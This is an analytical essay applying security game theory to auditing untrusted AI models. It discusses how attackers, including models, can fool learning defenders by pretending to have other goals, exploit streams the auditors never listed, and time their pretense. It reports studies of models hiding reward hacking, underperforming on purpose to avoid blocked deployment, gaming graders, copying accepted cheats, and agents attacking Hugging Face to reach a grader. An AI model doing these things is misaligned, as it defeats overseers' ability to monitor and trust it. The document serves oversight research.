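Rahman and colleagues compared the equilibrium plan with plans designed for quantal response. They designed a plan for each of six values of λ between 0.5 and 50, then tested every plan against attackers with each value. Repeating these 36 combinations for both networks and both versions of CVSS gave 144 scenarios. The quantal response plan did better than the equilibrium plan in all of them, even when the defender's estimate of λ was off by a factor of 100.

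The researchers had expected these plans to win by spreading decoys over more nodes. But in the 16-node network with the newer ratings, the plans covered the same five nodes as the equilibrium plan with nearly the same probabilities, and gained only by handling the tie better. These gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19.

The researchers then tested five values for each of five features of the game, such as the reward for a capture and the cost of decoys. Quantal response plans did better in all 25 settings, with reported gains of 46% to 175%. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding 100 points to every payoff would change all of them without changing anyone's decisions. The researchers also rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting, which may be why the gains look so much larger than in the main test, where the gain of 0.19 points was about a quarter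 of 1%. The researchers put more weight on the consistency of the result than on its size.

Most of these tests favored the quantal response plan, because the attackers followed the formula used to design it. A harder test tried a single plan, designed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers, many of whom chose targets in other ways. The plan did better than the equilibrium plan against 12 of them, slightly worse against four, and about the same against two. It gained up to 1.08 points against an attacker who treats all nearly best targets as equally good and picks the one worst for the defender. MATCH was built to withstand that kind of attacker.

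The study models every attacker as a formula, and both networks contain the same eight flaws. Each game lasts only one round, so the attacker cannot learn from it.

### A nearly perfect attacker

The four losses were small, between 0.12 and 0.24 points, and came from two kinds of attacker. One usually picks the best target but sometimes acts at random, and the other picks whatever would be best if the defender placed decoys uniformly. Rahman and colleagues conclude that planning for a perfect attacker is better only when the attacker is nearly flawless.

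The exception seems to be narrower than that, because both kinds of attacker apparently broke the tie in the defender's favor. In this test, the equilibrium plan was worth −77.55 with the tie broken that way and −78.87 with it broken the other way. The quantal response plan stayed near −77.8, so it would also have done better against a perfectly rational attacker that broke the tie against the defender.

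A very capable AI model may calculate well enough to fall under the exception, in which case a plan fitted to human mistakes would give up protection and gain nothing. The loss can be much larger than in the decoy network, as it was in the two-target game. But a model that calculates well has no particular reason to break ties in the defender's favor, and one that wanted to do harm would break them against the defender. A slight shift in coverage works well against such a model because it removes the tie.

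A defender who can't tell how well a model calculates can plan for a range of precision levels. In the 16-node network, a plan that averaged over all six values of λ did 0.01 or 0.02 points worse than the λ = 2 plan against the less precise attackers and 0.07 to 0.10 points better against the more precise ones.

The moderately confused attacker (λ = 0.5) did the most damage in the study. On the eight-node network, the best plan against it gave the defender −51.19, compared with −47.34 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1) and close to −48.94 against a nearly perfect one. This is no reason to expect stronger AI models to be safer, because λ measures only how reliably an attacker picks the best option from a fixed list. A more capable model might also do more harm with each success or find options that the defender had not considered.

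### Attackers who cannot see the plan

The equilibrium also assumes that the attacker learns the defender's odds. Undercover air marshals are hard to observe, and some attackers may not bother to watch. If the attacker doesn't learn the odds, committing to them can't influence its choice, and a Nash equilibrium describes the situation better.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker can see its plan. If guards may skip any target on their route and the attacker strikes only one target, every plan that is optimal when the attacker sees it is also a Nash equilibrium plan. The LAX police meet this condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers a single target. The auditor in the two-stream example meets it too, which is why a nearly even split was right in both cases against a model that only wanted to get some bad act through. The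 theorem doesn't cover the payoff, though, and in that example the loss was still lower if the model could see the odds.

Air marshals don't meet the condition because they have to fly complete tours. In one counterexample, a single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that the attacker never wants to attack.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
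|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. If the attacker can see the odds, the guard should cover the pair half the time, because any more would make target 2 more attractive than target 1. The attacker then strikes target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the odds, the guard should always cover the pair, since that helps whichever target is attacked. The attacker expects this and strikes target 2, so the defender gets −2. A defender who covers the pair half the time, wrongly believing the attacker can see the odds, gets −2.5.

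Such cases were uncommon when Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets. If the attacker could strike only once, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash equilibrium plan in fewer than 6% of games, even when guards could not skip targets. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, because some guards deter an attack but would do little to limit the damage from one. Those guards are worth posting only where the attacker can see them. In one example with two simultaneous attacks, the defender gets −5 if the attacker sees the odds and −12.5 if it doesn't. An untrusted model that handles thousands of tasks could misbehave in several of them at once, so the theorem is less reassuring for its overseers than for the LAX police.

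*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers intruders who see none of the defenses, intruders who find out exactly which nodes the defender is protecting, and intruders in between, who estimate the defenses from how often they have seen each one.

### Targets that never become the best choice

A defender can't always steer an attacker toward a preferred target, even when the attacker sees the odds and calculates perfectly. The defender usually breaks a tie between targets by moving a little coverage away from the one it wants attacked, but this isn't always possible when one guard covers several targets together. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 as a group or target 4 alone.

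| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Target 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

If the guard covers the group half the time, the attacker expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from target 4. In the standard solution, the attacker breaks the tie by striking target 2, which gives the defender 50. But no plan makes target 2 the attacker's single best choice. With less coverage of the group, the attacker prefers target 3, and with more coverage it prefers target 1 or target 4. Small adjustments to the standard plan therefore guarantee the defender only about 0.

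Guo and colleagues propose considering only targets that some plan can make the attacker's single best choice. In the example, the guard then covers the group slightly more than 9/14 of the time, so the attacker chooses target 4 and the defender gets about 8.8. They also prove that the problem disappears if guards may skip any target (as in Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem) and the preferred target has some coverage to remove. An auditor who can inspect only whole repositories could not skip individual tasks within them.

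The standard solution overstated what the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of randomly generated games, depending on the setting, and a better plan existed in 4% to 14%. The ten settings had 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards.

These rates are probably too high for most real problems. The failure depends on exact coincidences between payoffs, which are more likely when the payoffs are whole numbers between −5 and 5, as they were here. In the example, the attacker's payoffs for target 2 lie exactly midway between those for targets 1 and 3. If an unguarded target 2 were worth 2.1 to the attacker instead of 2, an even split would make it the single best choice, and the defender really could get 50. But the attacker would prefer it by only 0.05 points, so a slight mistake on either side would undo the plan. Exact coincidences are also more likely in computer networks, which often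 contain identical machines.

### Payoffs the defender does not know

In the two-target game, misjudging one attacker payoff was enough to spoil the best plan. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* reports similar experimental results, in which standard solutions were very sensitive to uncertainty about payoffs and performed poorly for the defender.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan that allows for several kinds of error at once. The defender assumes that the attacker might pick any target whose expected payoff is less than δ below the best, and prepares for whichever of these does the most damage. The plan is the same whether the defender misjudged the attacker's payoffs or the attacker misread the coverage or calculated badly.

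They also prove a limit on what this caution costs. Let G be the largest lead that the defender can give to any target it chooses, so that whichever target it picks, some plan makes that target better for the attacker than every other by at least G. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, and δ smaller than G,

value of the robust plan ≥ value of the standard plan on paper − δ/G

In the proof, the defender follows the standard plan most of the time, but with probability δ/G it uses the plan that makes its preferred target the clear favorite. This raises that target's lead to at least δ.

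In the two-target game, the defender can give target 1 a lead of 5 points and target 2 a lead of 6, so G is 5. With δ = 0.5, the robust plan and MATCH's plan are both an even split, worth 1.50. The attacker stays at target 2 as long as it values that target, when unguarded, at more than 1, which is half the value the defender assumed.

Planning for the most damaging attack on any target is not a good substitute for the robust plan. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which this approach and the standard plan both fall short of the robust plan by at least a quarter of the payoff range. However, the robust plan is hard to compute. Even a close approximation is NP-hard to find, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the plan may be impractical to compute for large games.

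Someone also has to choose δ. A defender who can only give a range for each payoff could instead minimize the largest regret, as Xu and colleagues did for ranger patrols. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes an earlier method of this kind for wildlife patrols, where payoffs change from season to season as animals migrate. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies the same idea to an attacker whose budget is known only to within a range.

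### Targets missing from the list

None of these methods protects a target that the defender has not listed. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) recommends worst-case planning partly because attackers' motives may differ from what defenders imagine. Worst-case planning removes the need to guess motives, but it covers only the incidents that somebody thought to include.

In the two-stream auditing example, the cautious split limits the loss to 2.86 whichever stream the model picks. Suppose the company overlooked a third stream, such as messages to other AI agents, in which a bad act does 6 units of harm. A model that noticed could cause a loss of 6 every time. If the company had listed the stream, it could have covered A about 61% of the time, B 3% and the messages 35%, for a loss of 3.87. The company can at least work out that an overlooked stream would break the guarantee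 only if a bad act there did more than 2.86 units of harm.

A defender may learn that some targets exist only when an adversary attacks them. In *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018), a defender tries to block an evader's routes through a network without a complete map, and discovers unknown links only when the evader uses them. An evader who always takes the best available route soon reveals the links that matter, but one who understood what the defender was learning could save a hidden link until it was most valuable.

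## Defenders who learn from an attacker's behavior

An evader who hides its best route exploits a defender who learns from attacks. An attacker can do the same to a defender who is trying to learn what the attacker wants. Officials' guesses about the attacker's aims can be wrong, so a defender might infer those aims from the attacker's choices instead. This works very well if the attacker always does whatever is best for it at the moment.

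### Learning from an honest attacker

Suppose the defender in the airport section's two-target game knows its own payoffs but not the attacker's. It starts by covering target 1 half the time, and the attacker strikes target 2. The defender then cuts coverage of target 1 to 1/4, and the attacker strikes target 1. The coverage at which the attacker switches targets must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The defender keeps trying the midpoint of this range, so each further attack halves it. After five attacks, the defender knows that the switching point is between 0.438 and 0.469, and after ten it knows the point to within 0.001. The true value is 5/11, or about 0.455. The defender never learns the attacker's payoffs, but its best plan depends only on the switching point.

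With many targets, the defender has to adjust many coverage probabilities at once. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) introduced the first method for this, but it was very slow in some games. Later methods need far fewer attacks. If the number of targets doubles, the upper limit on the attacks needed rises about 90-fold for the method in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) and eightfold for the one in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019). For the method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022), which finds an approximate answer, the limit slightly more than doubles.

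The Clinch algorithm relies on the fact that, when guards in a security game may skip any target, one of the defender's best plans is also the plan that leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff. So if the attacker strikes a target that has 30% coverage, this plan must cover that target at least 30% of the time. Clinch raises these minimums attack by attack until they can go almost no higher, then removes unneeded coverage.

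The defender must undergo an attack at each step, so this kind of learning suits fare dodging or poaching better than terrorism. It also assumes that the attacker's choices are sincere. Patrol records can mislead a planner even when poachers aren't trying to deceive anyone, and an attacker who knows that the defender is learning has a reason to deceive.

### Pretending to want something else

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that methods for learning a follower's payoffs depend on the follower behaving truthfully, but the follower could instead imitate one with different payoffs. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues analyze how this deception affects security games. They assume that the attacker can imitate any payoffs under which it still prefers unguarded targets, and that it never stops imitating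 them. They also ignore losses during the learning phase because they consider it short.

In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B, and nothing from a failure. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to cover A 3/4 of the time and B 1/4. The attacker strikes A, gaining 3/4 on average, and the defender loses 1/4. But if the attacker behaves as though A were worth 1, the defender learns to split its coverage equally. The attacker still strikes A, and now gains 3/2 on average while the defender loses 1/2.

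This defender would also choose an even split if it knew nothing about the attacker and planned for the most damaging attack. Gan and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker really wants, it can do no better than to lead the defender to such a worst-case plan, called a maximin strategy. The defender could have calculated that plan without observing the attacker at all. Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

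In the two-stream auditing example, the worst-case plan is the cautious split, with 5/7 of the auditing in stream A and 2/7 in stream B. Suppose the model only wants to get a bad act through and doesn't care which stream it uses. If it behaves honestly, the company learns to audit the streams almost equally and loses about 2.0 per bad act. If it instead imitates a model that wants to do as much harm as possible, the company settles on the cautious split. The model then acts in B, where its chance of escaping detection is 71% instead of about 50%. The loss rises to 2.86 per bad act, the same as if the company had ignored the model's behavior.

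Imitation can therefore wipe out what the defender gains from learning, but it can't push the defender below its worst-case guarantee. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proved that this limit holds in Stackelberg games generally. A follower who can imitate any payoffs can bring about exactly the outcomes that give the leader at least its worst-case guarantee. Checking the follower's choices for contradictions doesn't help, because the follower can produce each of these outcomes with a single, consistent set of fake payoffs.

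Outside security games, the follower's best pretense can be something other than hostility. Nguyen and Xu use the example of a couple who want to go out together, where the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. An honest follower goes along to the opera, but one who pretends they would go to basketball even alone gets the leader to choose basketball. The pretense works like a commitment and removes the leader's advantage from moving first.

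An attacker whose interests are the exact opposite of the defender's gains nothing by imitating another kind of attacker, because its honest behavior already leads the defender to adopt the worst-case plan. A defender whose records suggest an attacker bent on maximum harm therefore cannot easily tell whether the attacker has that aim or has quite different aims and benefits from the disguise.

Simulations give different estimates of how much the defender loses in a typical game when the attacker imitates another type. Nguyen and Xu found significant losses, which grew with the number of targets the attacker could lie about and with how far its lies could depart from the truth. Gan and colleagues found that the loss was "very marginal" when the attacker had to imitate one of 100 randomly generated types, but much larger when they added a type directly opposed to the defender. The difference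 seems to depend on which types the attacker can imitate, and a defender of an airport or a harbor would probably find the directly opposed type the easiest to believe.

Gan and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, in which the defender commits in advance to how it will use what it learns. In their example, the defender could announce that if it learns an even split is best, it will cover A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker posing as one who values both targets equally would then have to strike B, where it gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have gained by behaving honestly. In some simulated games, the best policy of this kind recovered nearly everything the defender would otherwise have lost.

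The threat works only if the attacker keeps up its pretense. An attacker willing to reveal itself could strike A and gain 1.5. Gan and colleagues exclude this possibility to keep the model simple, but a real attacker can stop pretending, just as an AI model that changes its behavior when it recognizes a test can change back afterwards.

### Dropping the pretense

Suppose the auditing example lasts two periods, and the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. Imitation would not help this attacker if it had to last both periods, but it can help if the attacker stops after the first. Let δ be the weight the attacker puts on the second period, from 0 if it cares only about the first to 1 if both periods matter equally.

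The defender begins by guarding each stream half the time. It treats the first attack as a sign of what the attacker wants and guards only that stream in the second period. An attacker who openly prefers A attacks it first and expects 10 × 1/2 = 5. The defender then guards A, so the attacker moves to B and gains 4. An attacker who pretends to prefer B attacks B first and expects only 4 × 1/2 = 2, but then gains 10 by attacking A while it is unguarded.

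open play = 5 + 4δ

pretense = 2 + 10δ

The attacker benefits from pretense when δ is above 1/2, because it gives up 3 now to gain 6 later. The entire gain of 6 comes from the defender's strong reaction to a single attack. If the defender moves less coverage in response, the attacker gains less later but still gives up 3 now.

| Coverage moved to the stream attacked first | Open play | Pretense | Pretense pays if |
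|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 + 4δ | 2 + 10δ | δ > 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 5 + 3.2δ | 2 + 8δ | δ > 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 5 + 3δ | 2 + 7δ | δ > 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 5 + 3.5δ | 2 + 6.5δ | Never |

If the defender shifts coverage by 0.15 or less, the attacker can't gain by pretending, even if it cares about the second period as much as the first. But this limit increases the defender's loss if the attacker was going to play openly anyway. The defender's best response to an honest attack on A would be to raise A's coverage to 5/7, a shift of about 0.21, which would cut the second-period loss to 2.86, compared with 3.5 for a shift of 0.15.

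The defender has to limit the shift in coverage more tightly in a longer game. If the first attack changed the coverage for the next ten periods instead of one, and the attacker valued them all equally, the attacker could collect its reward ten times for the same initial sacrifice. The defender would then have to keep the shift to 0.015 so that the attacker gains nothing by pretending.

Attackers who learn are open to the same kind of manipulation. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a follower who favors whichever action has given the best results so far, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. A leader who knows this can make one action rewarding for a while, then switch to a strategy that exploits the follower's good impression of it. A defender might leave a target lightly guarded until the attacker comes to favor it, then guard it heavily. In one class of games, this gives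 the leader a higher total payoff than the best fixed commitment against a perfectly rational follower. The proof requires that the leader can create the false impression and then benefit from it, which is not possible in every game.

### Responding slowly

The defender can also make pretense unprofitable by waiting before it acts on what it sees. Haghtalab and colleagues consider an attacker who knows how the defender learns and multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Suppose that payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the defender never reacts to an attack until D rounds later. Everything the attacker could gain by misleading the defender then lies at least D rounds away, and is worth at most

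ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

The attacker always picks a target whose payoff is within ε of the best, because it will not give up more than that in the current round. The defender can make ε as small as it likes by increasing D, and doesn't have to detect the lie or guess what the attacker is hiding.

The delay needed depends heavily on the attacker's patience, γ. Under Haghtalab and colleagues' formula, keeping ε at or below 0.05 requires a delay of 53 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 761 rounds if γ is 0.99.

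The attacker can still tell small lies. In the two-target game, where the attacker's payoffs span 8 points, an ε of 0.05 amounts to 0.4 points. Five attacks by an honest attacker were enough to locate the switching point fairly closely. With a patient attacker and a wait of 53 rounds after each test, the same five tests take about 270 rounds, and the attacker could still lie in the last two because they fall so near the switching point. Clinch can tolerate the resulting errors because it raises each minimum coverage by slightly less than an honest attack would justify.

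The price of all this is that the defender learns more slowly from honest behavior too. Haghtalab and colleagues measure the price by regret, the total payoff the defender gives up compared with using the best plan from the first round. If it simply repeated each test plan until the delay had passed, the delay would multiply the regret. Their method tests a plan for one round and then uses the best plan found so far while it waits. For n targets and T rounds, regret then grows roughly in proportion to

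n · (log T + 1/(1 − γ))

so the attacker's patience adds to the cost of learning instead of multiplying it. The added part is still ten times as large for a γ of 0.99 as for 0.9.

A defender rarely knows γ. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore run several copies of Clinch side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The fast copies produce results early, but a patient attacker may have corrupted them. The slower copies are more reliable, so the defender uses the fast copies' results only while they are compatible with the slower ones. The defender loses somewhat more this way than if it had known γ from the start.

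An attacker may discount the future partly because it might not be around for it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of dropping out after each round, for example because the police might arrest it, that alone gives a γ of 0.9. A defender who catches attackers more often can therefore safely learn from them faster. But an organization may outlast its members. If each new attacker shares its predecessor's aims and is willing to make sacrifices for them, arrests don't make the group less patient, and the defender has to base the delay on the organization's patience rather than the individual's.

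If an attacker values the distant future as much as the present, 1/(1 − γ) is infinite, so no delay is long enough. The defender can still use a plan that doesn't depend on the attacker's behavior. Gan and colleagues note that such plans can't be manipulated but are weaker than a plan based on accurate information. In the auditing example, a company that correctly learned that its model's only goal is to get something through would reduce its loss by about 0.86 per bad act, so learning is worth attempting there only if its mistakes and delays add less than that to the loss.

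## How AI models respond to tests, penalties and each other

In the two-stream auditing example, the model moved its bad acts to stream A because nobody was inspecting it. Real models respond to oversight in at least three ways. Training can make whatever escapes a penalty more common, even if the model has no information about the penalty. A model can reason about who is checking its work and adjust its behavior. Agents that share their work can copy whatever they have seen succeed. None of these requires a model with harmful goals, but in each case the rate of bad acts depends on the defenses, so a planner can't treat it as fixed.

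### A penalty that produced silence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often catch reward hacking by reading this reasoning.

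*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. The quoted results don't show whether reward hacking also rose in the comparison run, so the penalty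 may have had nothing to do with the 26% increase.

Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the signs in its solutions track the true number. Its written reasoning mentioned 89 of them and omitted 11. In a period of the same length at the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and omitting 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded 10% fewer shortcuts, although the true number rose by 26%. In the formula for expected loss, a · m · h, the attack rate a rises by the same 26% and the chance of a miss m more than triples, so the expected loss is about 4.1 times as high.

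The model could learn this behavior without planning it. Attempts that took a shortcut lost reward only if they discussed it, so training favored silence. The solver trained against an auditor also adapted through updates to its weights.

Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This precaution may not be enough, however. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which researchers penalized only models' final actions, and the models still learned to conceal reward hacking. The concealment carried over to new tasks.

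### Models that reason about the grader

A model that can work out how its task is graded can change its behavior without more training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied versions of its reasoning model o3 from before any safety training. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as a hidden test or someone reading the logs.

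During this stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general became more common on both kinds of test. It also increased in scenarios where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

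One comparison suggests that incentives affect how often the model remarks on being evaluated. Before taking a quiz, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. In another version, a low score would block deployment. Remarks about the evaluation became much more common during training, but only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

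More awareness did not always change what the model did. In a test where it could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misbehavior ended up close to where it began. On the other hand, OpenAI cites work from 2025 in which remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" did influence how often the production version of o3 misbehaved. OpenAI also compared the last checkpoint of this training stage with the version it deployed:

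| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Doing badly on purpose in a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI points out that safety training's apparent success in the second row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. It would be unwise to assume the first explanation after the Google run.

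*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test a model's goals without relying on its stated reasoning. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. A model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intend.

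Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models behave, so that neither copy could imitate an example. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

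| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

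Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models can recognize that as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 saw the conflict between grader and user as a test and gave the answer it thought an evaluator would want. The o3 results come from coding tasks and versions of the model without safety training, so they don't show how the public model would have behaved. But they are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes about its grader.

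Apollo's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which GLM-5.3 considers that developers might train future models on its actions, even though the scenarios did not mention training or future models. It sometimes reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit came from metagaming and attempts to please the grader during reinforcement learning.

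An attacker has to reason this way to mislead a defender that learns. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted it to have. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Højmark and Newman found the pattern while reading transcripts and describe it as occasional, so it shows that a current model can reason like this but not that it acts on a long-term plan.

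### Agents that copy what succeeds

Vaid ran 17 experiments on how agents respond to each other, with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed the predictions and analysis in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told agents not to write code to get around a test, and to report a problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

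When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards, so these two figures alone could mislead. Vaid therefore planted identical records in later experiments and changed one feature at a time. In one experiment, all 84 agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

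Missing one cheat can therefore do more damage than the cheat itself. At these rates, if one agent in a team of 16 cheats and the other 15 see the cheat accepted, about 14 of them will cheat too, compared with fewer than one on average if they see only honest work. A planner who counts each missed cheat as a separate loss would greatly underestimate the value of a better check.

Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

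Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents cheated more when a cheat was labeled "accepted" than when the same cheat was labeled "rejected". Agents may also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. If they do, a defender should probably remove rejected cheats from the record, though Vaid has not tested this.

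Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

The habit sometimes carried over to other tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

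Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading, and three rounds later 30% of agents were cheating. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% were. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect of an accepted cheat appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this evidence is not a sound basis for ranking companies.

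### Small changes in wording

Vaid traced much of the cheating in teams with empty records to one sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence.

The quantal response formula can measure such effects. In a choice between two options, the log odds equal λ times the difference in payoff, so a change in log odds shows how strongly a piece of information affects the choice. The table applies this measure to three of the models in Vaid's experiments. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the record showed an accepted cheat and Vaid added a note admitting that the test was faulty.

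| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in view | Cheating with one in view | Change in log odds | Change in log odds from the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | +4.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | +3.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | +1.9 | −1.2 |

A change of 2.5 to 5.4 points would shift the log odds by 1.9 to 4.1 in a human player with the laboratory value of λ, 0.76. Yet the accepted cheat changed only what the agent knew about how the system had treated a teammate, while the rules and the tests stayed the same.

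Højmark and colleagues also measure their main results in log odds. For the broken promises, the gap between the two beliefs was 0.7 in the early version of o3 and 4.2 in the late one. Either λ rose, meaning that the model became better at choosing what it wanted, or the model came to care more about the grader. These percentages alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A defender who only wants to predict the model's choices needs only the product of λ and how much the model cares about the grader.

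A value of λ fitted to a model in one situation could therefore be badly wrong in another. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record showed no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it showed one, so a prediction based on the first case would be wrong by a factor of nearly ten in the second. The laboratory researchers had a similar problem with people, and got better predictions by adding up the features that players could see. That approach may suit language models too, with features such as whether the record shows an accepted cheat. The effects don't simply add up, though, since two more accepted cheats raised GPT-4.1's rate only to 94%.

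### When a check gives agents a reason to attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found one another on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) models the decision whether to attack as a game among many similar agents and works out when none of them would.

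By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained the answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for access to the grader or information about it. The published version of the test did make this check, but OpenAI's own version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

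In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless the agents' confidence that the grader checks, π, is higher than

π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄)

Here η is the risk that agents see in attacking, ψ is how far a single attacker can alter the record that the grader would check, and εaM̄ is how far all of them together can, which grows with the peak number of agents, M̄. The same condition can be written as odds. An attack can pay only if

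π / (1 − π) > η / (ψ + εaM̄)

If the risk and the attackers' combined reach are equal, the threshold is 50%. Either tripling the risk or cutting the attackers' reach to a third raises it to 75%. If the attackers cannot alter the record, the threshold is 100%, so nobody attacks, however sure they are that the grader checks.

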